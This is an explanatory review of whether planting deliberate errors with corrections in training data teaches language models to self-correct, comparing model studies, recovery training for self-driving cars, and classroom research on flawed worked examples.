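# Training language models to find and fix errors by showing them deliberately flawed examples

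## Why show a learner mistakes on purpose

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on narrower material, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. These solutions normally contain no mistakes, but some researchers add them deliberately, usually followed immediately by the correction, in the hope that the model will learn to notice and fix its own mistakes. Teachers use a similar device called the flawed worked example, a step-by-step solution containing a deliberate mistake.

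A planted error is a mistake that someone puts into a text on purpose, while an own error is one that the model makes unprompted while generating an answer. Planted errors are easy to produce in bulk, and whoever plants one knows the correct step. But users encounter only own errors, so training on planted errors is useful only if the model also gets better at finding and fixing its own.

### Writing without an eraser

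A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the question and everything written so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token; the program picks one, appends it and starts again. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ as a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

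Here $y_1$ is the first token of the answer and $y_T$ is the last. Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to one token after reading the context, which consists of the question and all earlier tokens. None of the factors represents deleting a token. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that opens a sentence by naming a quantity it cannot yet compute. Because the model cannot erase the sentence, it can only add text saying that the step was wrong, followed by a better step.

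A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) uses long multiplication as an example. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, the model has to add 9,872 and 86,380, which makes 96,252. If it makes a carrying error and writes 106,252, the product will be 7,016,652 instead of 7,006,652, even if the two remaining additions are correct.

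A mistake in the context can carry through to later answers, and it can also make new mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn, then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did on turn 100, including the bigger models. The likely reason is that a model trained to produce probable continuations will continue a history full of errors by making more of them.

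*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a single false value can persist in a model's work. A small model, Qwen3-8B, kept a counter that went up by one at every step. Around step 100, Serval added 10 to the counter in the model's record, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the false value. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps. The model could count correctly, but it continued from whatever number was already in its record.

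Both experiments used models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Sinha's group also tested "thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before each answer. These models' accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. GPT-5, in its thinking mode, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn. So a model that generates text token by token does not necessarily build on its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues could not say whether this was due to the training or to the models no longer seeing their earlier reasoning.

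### Whose text the model trains on

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example texts and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each next token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and developers adjust the model to favour the answers that scored well. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two to ways of learning chess. Supervised fine-tuning on an expert's solutions is like watching a grandmaster play superb moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing game after game with no coach. Learners practise in positions from their own games, but find out only who won, not which move lost the game.

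During supervised fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote, and that text is usually correct. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. A difference like this between the cases a model trained on and the cases it later meets is called a distribution shift. According to several studies reviewed in *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), this shift is why skills learned by reinforcement learning tend to carry over to new problems better than skills learned by supervised fine-tuning.

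Accumulating errors don't explain every failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this explanation assumes the model learned to predict the next token accurately in the first place. They built a simple planning task on which a model trained to predict each token from the correct preceding text fails to learn this. Practice at recovering from errors would not address the cause of such a failure.

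### Four abilities under one name

"Self-correction" covers several abilities, and results in this field are hard to interpret unless those abilities are separated. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) distinguishes three: noticing that a solution contains an error, locating the first wrong step, and producing a correct solution. Detection in the full sense combines noticing and locating. Repair means replacing the wrong step with a right one.

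The fourth ability is leaving correct work alone. Flagging a correct step as wrong is a false alarm. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compared several training methods on mathematics problems and found that some produced many corrections but scored worse than methods that produced fewer.

Language models can be better at fixing errors than at finding them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models at the time were poor at finding a mistake in a chain of reasoning but much better at correcting it when told where it was. Finding mistakes has remained difficult. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that strong models struggle to identify the first wrong step in a student's work even when given a correct solution, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still treats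 finding the error as the main constraint.

A model told where an error is may still fail to fix it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a small classifier used a model's internal states to flag 178 steps that were wrong. When told that the step looked suspicious, the model corrected at best 11.8% of them. The classifier also wrongly flagged 22 correct steps, and under most wordings of the message the model left all of them unchanged. This could reflect an ability to leave correct steps alone, but a model that mostly repeats itself whatever the message would produce the same result.

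Li goes further and argues that detection and repair are largely independent. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong and repaired 26.8% of them, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and repaired 29.1%. These are old models, and the detection figures may be misleading because Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would score 100%. The repair figures still show that a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without identifying its original mistake.

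### What a repair is worth, and what a false alarm costs

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and each goes wrong with probability 2%, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 come out right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

Now let the model catch and repair 40% of its errors on the spot, before later steps build on them. The rate of errors that survive falls from 2% to 1.2% per step, and the chance of a clean solution becomes

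$$(1 - 0.02 \times 0.6)^{20} = 0.988^{20} \approx 0.79.$$

Even a checker that misses most errors cuts failures from about a third of solutions to about a fifth. Repair has a larger effect on how long a solution can be. Sinha and colleagues derive that a model with step accuracy $p$ keeps its success rate above $s$ for about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. For a success rate of one half, that gives 34 steps without repair and 57 with it.

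The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant along the chain, but it often doesn't. *LEAD* (2026), which addresses what its title calls the "no-recovery bottleneck", also reports that accuracy falls quickly over long sequences of easy steps. Another reason the 79% is probably a little high is that a repaired error stays in the context. If errors in the context lead to more errors, the steps after a repair will go wrong more than 2% of the time.

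False alarms are the bigger threat to the gain. If 980 of 1,000 steps are right and checking repairs 8 of the 20 wrong ones, then spoiling 8 of the right ones, fewer than 1% of them, cancels the gain. When checking spoils half a percent of correct steps, the chance of a clean solution is 71% instead of 79%. At one percent it is 64%, which is worse than not checking at all. A false alarm that ends with the model writing the same step again only takes extra time. The better the model already is, the more correct steps it can spoil and the fewer wrong ones it can repair.

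A model that checks its own answers can spoil right ones as well as fix wrong ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. The model corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. Whether 7.5% is low, as the paper describes it, depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. At those two rates, checking raises accuracy only if more than about 16% of the first answers are wrong.

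In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked five models to review their own answers to college-level materials science questions. The review made 342 right answers wrong and fixed only 233 wrong ones. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer was lost, the model had found fault with it by mistake. The loss was largest on the easy questions, as would be expected where more of the original answers are right.

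More recent results are more favorable. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on six benchmarks and found that, with the models pooled, a second look improved the score on every benchmark. The gain was clearest on a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but mechanical to check. A second look removed about two thirds of the errors there on average, and at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong. On the tests of general reasoning and expert knowledge, up to 13.25% of one model's answers went from right to wrong. All three experiments relied on prompting alone, so training on planted errors has to do better than simply asking a model to look again.

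### The puzzle, and how drivers met it first

A model trained only on perfect solutions gets no examples of mistakes being corrected. Ordinary text contains few because, as Ye and colleagues note, people who spot an error in their own writing delete it before anyone else reads it. Adding errors and their corrections to the training data supplies these examples. But supervised training raises the probability of the tokens the model is trained on, so the model may also learn to make the errors.

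Developers can leave the wrong tokens out of what the model learns to predict, a technique called loss masking. With the mistake masked, only the correct step remains to be learned, so Ye and colleagues also ask why developers shouldn't train on that step directly. If including the mistake helps, it must be because the model practises writing the correct step after a wrong one, which it can't do with a solution without errors.

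Engineers who train cars to steer by imitation have faced this problem for more than thirty years. Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a network that learned to steer a van in under five minutes by watching a human driver. *ADAPS* (2019) quotes Pomerleau's warning that the network must be shown how to recover as well as how to drive accurately. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains that if the expert always keeps near the centre of the road, the network has no example of getting back there from the side. A small steering error then takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, where the next error is likely to be larger.

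More examples of perfect driving do not seem to fix this. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that the problem remained with ten times as much data. In one simulated run, the researchers twice forced the steering to one side for 300 milliseconds. The imitator failed to recover from the second disturbance and hit the guardrail.

Practice from bad positions does help, and driving researchers took care to keep the car from also learning the bad driving. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) added noise to a human driver's steering and recorded how the driver brought the car back. The network learned from the recovery and not from the veering, which is similar to the aim of loss masking. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) shifted the car by up to half a metre in recorded paths, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and computed a smooth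 way back. These altered examples got one tenth of the normal weight in training to keep the network from learning to swerve.

The analogy is limited because lane keeping is an easier case than calculation. A car is off by some distance and some angle, random shifts cover that range well, and the displacement is visible through the windscreen. Wrong steps in a calculation vary far more, and a sum with a carrying error looks like any other number. The driving work also mixes two kinds of practice. ChauffeurNet uses deviations introduced on purpose, whereas in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) the network drives in a simulator learned from real video and practises recovering from deviations it has caused itself.

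The first attempts to apply the idea to language models produced conflicting results. Ye and colleagues included mistakes and their corrections in a model's initial training and got higher accuracy on artificial school math problems than with the same amount of error-free text. Wu and colleagues added planted errors when fine-tuning existing small models and saw little improvement. These results leave open whether practice on planted errors teaches a model to catch its own errors or only to recognize the kinds that were planted.

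## What students gain from flawed worked examples

Psychologists have tested flawed worked examples on students for about two decades, mostly in mathematics and mostly with children aged 8 to 14. If studying planted errors makes students better at mathematics, that is some reason to expect the same idea to work on a language model. The results are mixed and depend heavily on what the comparison group in each experiment did instead.

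### A wrong step on a worksheet

Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, describe algebra worksheets that show the work of invented students. On one of them, Himanshu has to solve

$$x^2 + 8x - 48 = 0$$

by factoring, which means rewriting the left side as $(x + a)(x + b)$. Multiplying the brackets out gives $x^2 + (a+b)x + ab$, so the two numbers must multiply to −48 and add up to 8. The numbers 12 and −4 do both, and the solutions are $x = -12$ and $x = 4$.

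In the flawed version, Himanshu uses 24 and −2. They multiply to −48 but add to 22, so Himanshu has factored a different equation. One resulting solution is $x = 2$, but putting 2 into the original equation gives −28 instead of 0. The student reads that the factors are wrong, explains why 24 and −2 can't work, and then solves a similar equation without help.

The error is useful because it is half right, and a student who has learned only that the numbers must multiply to −48 would accept it. Researchers usually choose mistakes that students really make. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) uses mistakes from published studies of fraction errors. One common mistake is to add the numerators and keep the larger denominator, so that 1/4 + 1/8 comes out as 2/8, which is just 1/4 again. In the study's computer tutor, a fictional character makes a mistake like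 this. The student picks what went wrong from three options, solves the problem correctly, and chooses advice for the character.

In both designs, the student knows from the start that something is wrong. The student's task is therefore easier than that of a language model checking its own work, where most steps are correct and nothing marks the errors.

### Gains that appeared a week later

The best-known experiments used a web-based program to teach decimals to middle-school students. In the first, *Can Erroneous Examples Help Middle-School Students Learn Decimals?* (2011), Isotani, Adams and colleagues had 255 students either study flawed examples, study correct worked examples, or solve problems with some support. Scores rose from the first test to the last, but students given flawed examples did no better than the others. The researchers thought flawed examples might be less effective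 than they had supposed, but they also suspected their presentation of the errors and began redesigning it.

In the next experiment, reported in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) had 208 students either find, explain and correct a fictional student's errors or solve equivalent problems with feedback. The two groups did not differ significantly on an immediate test, but a week later the students who had worked on errors scored higher, with $d = 0.62$. Like the effect size $g$, $d$ is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.62 means that the average student who had worked on errors scored higher than about 73% of the other group.

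McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, repeated the experiment with 390 students. Again, the groups did not differ on the immediate test, but the students who had worked on errors did better a week later. Their advantage ($d = 0.33$) was about half as large as in the earlier experiment, and put their average student above about 63% of the others. The larger experiment probably gives the better estimate, but finding the same pattern twice is fairly good evidence that the delay matters.

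McLaren and colleagues relate the pattern to research on "desirable difficulties", in which harder practice leads to deeper and longer-lasting learning. The students given flawed examples did find them harder. They liked the lessons less than the problem solvers did and found the program more awkward to use.

Difficulty alone doesn't seem to have produced the gain, however. In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) used logs of the actions of students who had learned decimals in this way to estimate how confused and frustrated they were. Students working on flawed examples were more confused and frustrated than problem solvers. But in both groups, more confused students tended to score lower on both tests, although the link was weaker among those working on errors. Richey and colleagues conclude that the students working on flawed examples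 learned more despite their confusion.

By contrast, students using the fraction tutor showed no measurable benefit from flawed examples. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues analysed the results of 75 undergraduates who spent up to 20 minutes on six problems. Of these students, 39 worked with flawed examples and 36 without. Everyone took an 18-question test of fraction arithmetic before and after. Both groups improved, and their gains did not differ significantly. A conference abstract about the same tutor, by Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues, is titled *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*.

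That title overstates the evidence. The researchers found that their data were 2.8 times as likely if the two tutors were equally good as if they were not, which by the usual convention counts as "anecdotal" support. An experiment with 75 students has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.65 standard deviations, which is larger than the gain in either decimals experiment.

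The second test also came immediately after the lesson. Adams and McLaren found no benefit at that point either, so the fraction result does not contradict their finding of a delayed benefit. But the evidence for that delayed benefit comes from only one research group, one topic and one piece of software.

### Compared with correct examples

Adams and McLaren compared students who studied flawed examples with students who solved problems. Only the first group had written-out solutions to study, and those solutions contained mistakes. Written-out solutions help students even when they are correct, so the gain could have come from having solutions to study rather than from the mistakes in them. To find out what the mistakes add, researchers would need to compare flawed solutions with correct ones. That comparison is also more relevant for training language models, since the alternative to flawed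 solutions there is usually correct ones.

The decimals researchers had planned to compare flawed worked examples with correct ones. According to the project description from the US Institute of Education Sciences, every control group would see correct worked examples. The unsuccessful 2011 experiment did include such a group, and its students' misconceptions declined the most.

Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning*, gave 74 fourth- and fifth-graders pairs of solutions to problems about the size of decimals. One group compared correct solutions with incorrect ones, and the other compared pairs of correct solutions. The pupils who saw errors learned the correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. They also talked more about correct concepts, such as how large a decimal is, while explaining the examples. This appears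 to be the experiment that Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson published in 2012, which later papers often cite in favour of flawed examples.

Durkin's follow-up, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), is less encouraging. Durkin randomly assigned 342 pupils to compare correct and incorrect examples side by side, study them one after the other, or study only correct ones. After about two hours of work with a partner, the groups did not differ overall in their grasp of concepts, use of procedures or frequency of typical errors. The follow-up deserves more weight than the original because it had more than four times as many pupils.

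In algebra, the evidence favours flawed examples somewhat more, at least for understanding. *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra* (Booth, Lange and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in classes that practised equations with a computer tutor. In the first, students who explained worked examples during practice understood the concepts better than students who only practised. The second compared types of example and suggested that incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones, may be especially good for conceptual understanding.

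Earlier work, Booth, Siegler and colleagues' *Improving skill at solving equations through better encoding of algebraic concepts*, gives some idea of the size of the gains. After the lessons, students who explained examples answered 7% more of the conceptual questions correctly, while the control group answered 1% fewer. The number of equations they could solve rose by 10%, compared with 5% for the control group, but this difference was not significant. These figures combine students who explained correct examples with those who explained flawed ones, so they are mostly evidence for explaining examples in general.

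The experiment with Himanshu's equation better separates the effects of studying examples, seeing errors and explaining errors. It divided 206 students from eleven algebra classes into four groups. The first studied correct solutions and explained them. The second studied flawed solutions and explained the error. The third saw the correct solution but had to explain why a particular mistake, such as using 24 and −2, would have been wrong. The fourth had no examples and solved twice as many problems. Barbieri and Silla report that all three groups with examples outscored the fourth by similar amounts on questions about concepts, but only the group that studied flawed solutions outscored it on solving equations.

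The group that saw errors did better on equations than the problem solvers, but did not score significantly higher than the other two groups with examples. Barbieri and Silla call the advantage over the problem solvers modest. About a quarter of the final tests were missing, mostly, the researchers think, for ordinary reasons such as absences.

In a more recent experiment, flawed examples did help pupils more than correct ones. In *Analysing The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Third-Grade Students' Problem-Solving Proficiency*, García Olivares, del Olmo-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) worked with 85 eight- and nine-year-olds in Spain over six weekly sessions. Pupils who practised on flawed examples scored higher on a test of 14 word problems, after adjusting for how well they did at the start.

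This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. The researchers assigned whole classes, two to each method, so an unusually good class could account for part of the result. Also, the pupils with flawed examples had to find and fix the mistakes, while the others only had to read a correct solution before solving the next problem. The extra work itself may have helped, regardless of the errors. This second problem is common in the field, because an error gives students something to do with an example they could otherwise skim.

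### Two averages that answer different questions

In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers and found that flawed examples improved learning by an average of $g = 0.136$, which they describe as statistically significant but weak. The average was higher when students explained the error or received an explanation of it.

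*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies and found a much larger effect, $g = 0.48$. Some of those studies used flawed examples, but neither the 0.48 nor its difference from 0.136 shows whether flawed examples work well.

The 0.48 mostly measures the benefit of studying solutions at all. According to the University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, it came from a comparison with more standard practices such as solving practice problems. Alemdag and colleagues compared flawed examples with either problem solving or correct examples, and their average mixes the two. Correct examples are a tougher comparison, because students who study them already get most of the benefit of examples.

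A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that studying a correct example is worth 0.48 more than solving a problem, and that putting an error into the example changes its value by some amount $e$. If a share $f$ of the comparisons are with problem solving and the rest are with correct examples, the average comes out at

$$g \approx e + 0.48f.$$

If the average is 0.136, $e$ is zero when $f$ is about 28%. If half of the comparisons are with problem solving, $e$ is about −0.10, and the error makes the example slightly worse. These assumptions are crude. The two reviews drew on different collections of experiments, and problem solvers who get feedback from a computer tutor, as they did in the decimals experiments, probably fall less far behind. Still, the 0.136 average doesn't isolate the benefit of the error itself, which could be zero.

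In the review by Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, studies that used only correct examples showed larger effects than studies that used incorrect ones, whether alone or mixed with correct ones. This is the most direct evidence in either review against using flawed examples. But the comparison is between different experiments, which may also have differed in their topics, students and tests.

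It also seems to rest on few studies. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), covered 40 articles, only seven of which used incorrect examples. Its average effect was 0.43, and the type of example made no significant difference. Individual effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and about 94% of the variation between them could not be explained by chance. With results this scattered, adding or removing a handful of studies can change which type of example appears more effective.

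Taken at face value, a gain of 0.136 standard deviations is small. It would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, or add about 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who had studied errors would score higher about 54% of the time. Nobody would notice the gain in a single class, though a teacher might still want it if it took no extra lesson time.

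An effect of this size is also very hard to detect. An experiment would need about 850 students in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the largest experiment described above had 390 in total. If the true effect is near the average, most experiments of ordinary size will miss it, and those that detect it will tend to overstate it. A null result from 75 undergraduates is therefore expected, and the 0.62 that Adams and colleagues found is probably too high as a general estimate. The true effect may be larger in some settings than in others.

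### Solving problems, understanding them and finding errors

Most of these experiments measured how well students solved new problems, how well they understood the underlying ideas, or both. A student can do well on one and poorly on the other. In a test of problem solving, students solve equations. In a test of concepts, they might decide whether $4x - 3$ is the same as $3 - 4x$, a question from Booth's project, or whether a given curve has a highest point. Booth and colleagues found clearer gains in conceptual understanding, whereas in Barbieri and Silla's experiment the flawed examples had a clear advantage only for solving equations, so the literature doesn't establish which of the two skills benefits more from studying errors.

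Few of the experiments measured whether students became better at finding errors, although that is what a language model's developers would most like to know. According to its description, the decimals project planned to have students judge whether worked examples were correct in tests before and after the lessons. The closest result that Adams and colleagues highlight is that students who had practised on flawed examples were more accurate at judging whether their own test answers were right ($d = 0.49$).

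This finding is the closest to what training language models on flawed examples aims to achieve, since the students practised on someone else's errors and then judged their own answers. It should be interpreted carefully, though, because how accurately students judge their answers depends partly on how many are right. A student who believes every answer is correct will judge 80% of them accurately if 80% are right, but only 60% if 60% are right. The two groups scored similarly on the immediate test, so better judgement there would reflect a real difference in checking. On the test a week later, the students who had studied errors got more answers right, which alone could have made them look like better judges.

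Durkin's larger experiment was less encouraging. After the lessons, about 36% of the pupils were still highly confident when they made errors, and the lessons did not reduce the misconceptions that pupils held most strongly. Durkin also found no overall advantage for flawed examples in how often pupils made the typical mistakes.

Flawed examples may also teach students about wrong methods without making them better at using the right ones. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues describe an experiment by Heemsoth and Heinze (2014), who taught sixth-graders to multiply and divide fractions over 11 lessons. Students who studied flawed examples understood incorrect strategies better, but only those who already knew the subject well improved their knowledge of fractions.

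None of these measures shows whether students wrongly flag correct solutions. A student who has just worked through a dozen flawed solutions may start to suspect correct ones, and a test of ordinary problems would not reveal it. García Olivares and colleagues mixed some correct examples into the practice and told pupils that an example might or might not contain an error, so that they would not assume every solution was wrong. However, the final test scored only the pupils' solutions to new word problems, not whether they could tell a correct solution from a flawed one.

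## When flawed examples help students, and what that predicts for models

Because results with flawed worked examples vary widely, many researchers study when they work. A developer who plants errors in a model's training data faces many of the same choices as a teacher: whether to explain the error, how hard to make it, and whether to use the learner's own mistakes or somebody else's.

### An error with an explanation

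Alemdag and colleagues found that flawed examples help more when they come with an explanation of the error. Stark, Kopp and Fischer tested this with 153 medical students, who learned to diagnose patients from worked cases. Some students studied cases with errors and others studied cases without them. Within each group, some received only the correct answer as feedback, while others received a detailed explanation. The errors helped mainly when students also got the detailed explanation, and differences in study time or prior knowledge did not account for the result. A student who sees only the right diagnosis can infer that the reasoning went wrong somewhere, but not where or why.

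Asking students to explain examples doesn't seem to help with every kind of example. Barbieri and Silla note that in the large meta-analysis of worked examples in mathematics, studies that asked students to explain the examples found smaller effects than studies that didn't. Both findings can be true. Writing explanations takes time, and a correct solution is useful even to a student who merely follows it, whereas a flawed solution with no explanation leaves the student with a wrong step and no reason to reject it. Still, both results come from comparisons between different experiments.

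Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reviewed 40 studies of flawed examples in mathematics, medicine and science, and also concluded that the benefit depends on the prompts and feedback that accompany the error. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, says that the difficulty of the task and the student's prior knowledge matter too. It recommends asking students why a step is wrong and how they would fix it, and using more error analysis as they gain expertise.

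### An error the learner can find

If nobody points out the error in an example, students have to find it themselves to learn from it. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, divided 128 students into four groups, whose example programs contained syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, as a missing bracket does. A semantic error follows those rules but makes the program do the wrong thing, such as stopping a loop one item too early. Students found and fixed the syntactic errors fairly accurately, and those whose examples contained them learned more. Students rarely noticed the semantic errors, and including them made no difference to how much students learned.

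Most wrong steps in a model's chain of thought, such as carrying mistakes, resemble the semantic errors.

How hard an error is to find also depends on the student. In Heemsoth and Heinze's fractions experiment, only the advanced pupils gained from flawed examples, while the weaker pupils learned more from correct ones. Große and Renkl (2007) likewise found a benefit only for learners with strong prior knowledge, and it appeared on problems unlike those they had practised.

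Other experiments suggest the opposite. Barbieri and Booth (2016), as summarised by Barbieri and Silla, found that flawed algebra examples particularly helped students with low prior knowledge, perhaps because the examples drew attention to the parts of a problem where those students tended to go wrong. *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024) recommends a mixture of correct and incorrect examples for students who know little about a subject. Students who studied the mixture did better than those who saw only one kind, but students who solved problems and received corrections did just as well.

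These results may conflict less than they appear to. A student who meets an unmarked error has to recall the correct method, find the step that departs from it and work out why that step fails. A student who doesn't know the method can't begin. If the worksheet points to the error or sets a correct solution beside it, the student no longer has to do most of that work. Prior knowledge would therefore matter most when the lesson gives the least help.

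### Why an error might teach anything

Psychologists call knowing what doesn't work and why "negative knowledge". In Siegler's theory, a student knows several strategies for a type of problem, and these compete each time the student meets such a problem. Seeing why a wrong strategy fails weakens it, so the student uses the right one more often. *The effect of worked examples on student learning* (Barbieri, Booth and colleagues, 2021) pairs this with a theory by Ohlsson, in which explaining an error helps the student identify the features of the problem that make the solution wrong. In Himanshu's equation, that feature is the sum of the two numbers, which the student can also check in the next equation.

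However, negative knowledge may not be what improves students' mathematics. In Heemsoth and Heinze's experiment, students' gains in negative knowledge did not explain the effect of flawed examples on what they learned about fractions.

Flawed examples could also work by removing misconceptions. Barbieri and Silla checked this using worksheets from 192 of the 206 students in the experiment with Himanshu's equation. Coders searched the practice problems for 41 conceptual errors that the examples addressed, ignoring arithmetic slips. All three groups given examples made fewer of these errors than students who only solved problems. On a standardised scale, the reduction was 0.275 for students who explained a displayed error, 0.244 for those who explained a correct solution, and 0.187 for those who saw a correct solution and explained why a particular mistake would have been wrong.

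Barbieri and Silla then estimated how much of the gain on the concepts test came about through this reduction. The estimate, known as an indirect effect, is a product:

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is the change in errors that the examples produced, and $b$ is the change in test score associated with each one-unit change in errors. For correct examples, $a$ was −0.244 and the indirect effect was 0.13, so $b$ was about −0.53. Random assignment makes $a$ a fair estimate of a causal effect, but not $b$. Students who made fewer errors on the worksheets may just have been better at algebra, although the analysis adjusted for their scores before the lessons.

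Even if the estimate is right, correct examples removed misconceptions about as well as flawed ones did, which Barbieri and Silla had not expected. Fewer misconceptions may explain why examples beat problem solving, but they don't explain why a teacher should put errors into them. The data also offer little support for the idea that students benefit from learning to anticipate errors, since the group that practised anticipating them had the smallest reduction in misconceptions.

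One effect did seem specific to displayed errors. Students who explained them wrote somewhat more about the steps of the solution, and students who wrote more about steps later solved more equations. However, this indirect effect was only 0.06 and just missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.054$). Because the problem solvers wrote no explanations, Barbieri and Silla could compare the displayed-error group only with the other two groups that had examples. The displayed-error group had not scored significantly higher than either, so there may be no advantage for the indirect effect to explain.

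Barbieri and Silla also mention a simpler possibility. Students with examples could compare their practice problems with a worked solution on the same sheet, which gave them feedback that the problem solvers did not have.

### Making the mistake yourself

In all these experiments, the error was somebody else's, but in another line of research people make the errors themselves. A participant sees a word with its partner missing, such as "taste – ?", guesses the partner, and then sees the right answer, "mouth". Nearly all the guesses are wrong, but people who guess first usually remember the pair better than people who spend the same time studying it.

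Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia (2021), in *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning*, reviewed this research and concluded that learners need to see the correct answer after the error. Being told only that they were wrong doesn't help. Learners must also make the error themselves. In an experiment by Metcalfe and Xu, described in the review, people remembered correct answers better after making an error, but not after hearing someone else make one.

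The kind of error may matter as well. If the prompt is "band – ?" and the answer is "drum", the guess "guitar" is wrong but related. Several experiments found a larger benefit when the wrong guess was related to the answer, though a later one found some benefit from unrelated guesses too. People are also more likely to correct errors they made with high confidence.

Kapur found a similar advantage for students' own errors in lessons about complex problems. In what Kapur calls productive failure, students attempt a hard problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023) describes an experiment in which Kapur compared this with having students evaluate their peers' wrong solutions. Both groups then received the same lesson. The students who had made their own failed attempts understood the concepts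 better and were better at applying them to new problems. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples* reports signs that studying other people's failed attempts before a lesson works better than starting with the lesson, though not as well as failing first-hand.

Wong's own experiment tried to separate the effect of making an error from the effect of seeing one. Forty undergraduates studied two passages of 20 sentences each, one on cyclones and one on vaccines. For one passage, they rewrote every sentence with a deliberate mistake and then corrected it. For the other, they found and corrected mistakes that another student had written, and also restated each sentence correctly in their own words. On the test, they had to apply the ideas to a distant subject, for instance, using what they knew about vaccines to answer questions about managing forests.

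Students averaged 2.80 points for the passage with their own mistakes and 2.03 for the one with a peer's mistakes ($d = 0.61$). Their scores after correcting a peer's mistakes were not measurably higher than those of students in an earlier experiment who had only restated the text. After the test, however, 22 of the 40 students rated correcting a peer's mistakes as at least as effective as making their own.

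The students planted these errors on purpose, with the right answer in front of them, so the errors were not their own in the ordinary sense. There is also reason to doubt that the technique works. In *Erring on the Side of Caution*, Mera, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2024) failed in two experiments to reproduce the basic finding that deliberate mistakes improve memory. In their laboratory experiment, 45 students in Britain studied 36 scientific definitions, half by writing and correcting a mistake and half by copying. Recall did not differ significantly. An online experiment with trivia facts had the same result.

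Copying was the least effective method in the original research, so the benefit of deliberate mistakes should have been easiest to see in a comparison with copying. Neither replication compared a learner's own mistakes with a peer's, but Wong's result now looks much less secure. The evidence from unintended errors is stronger.

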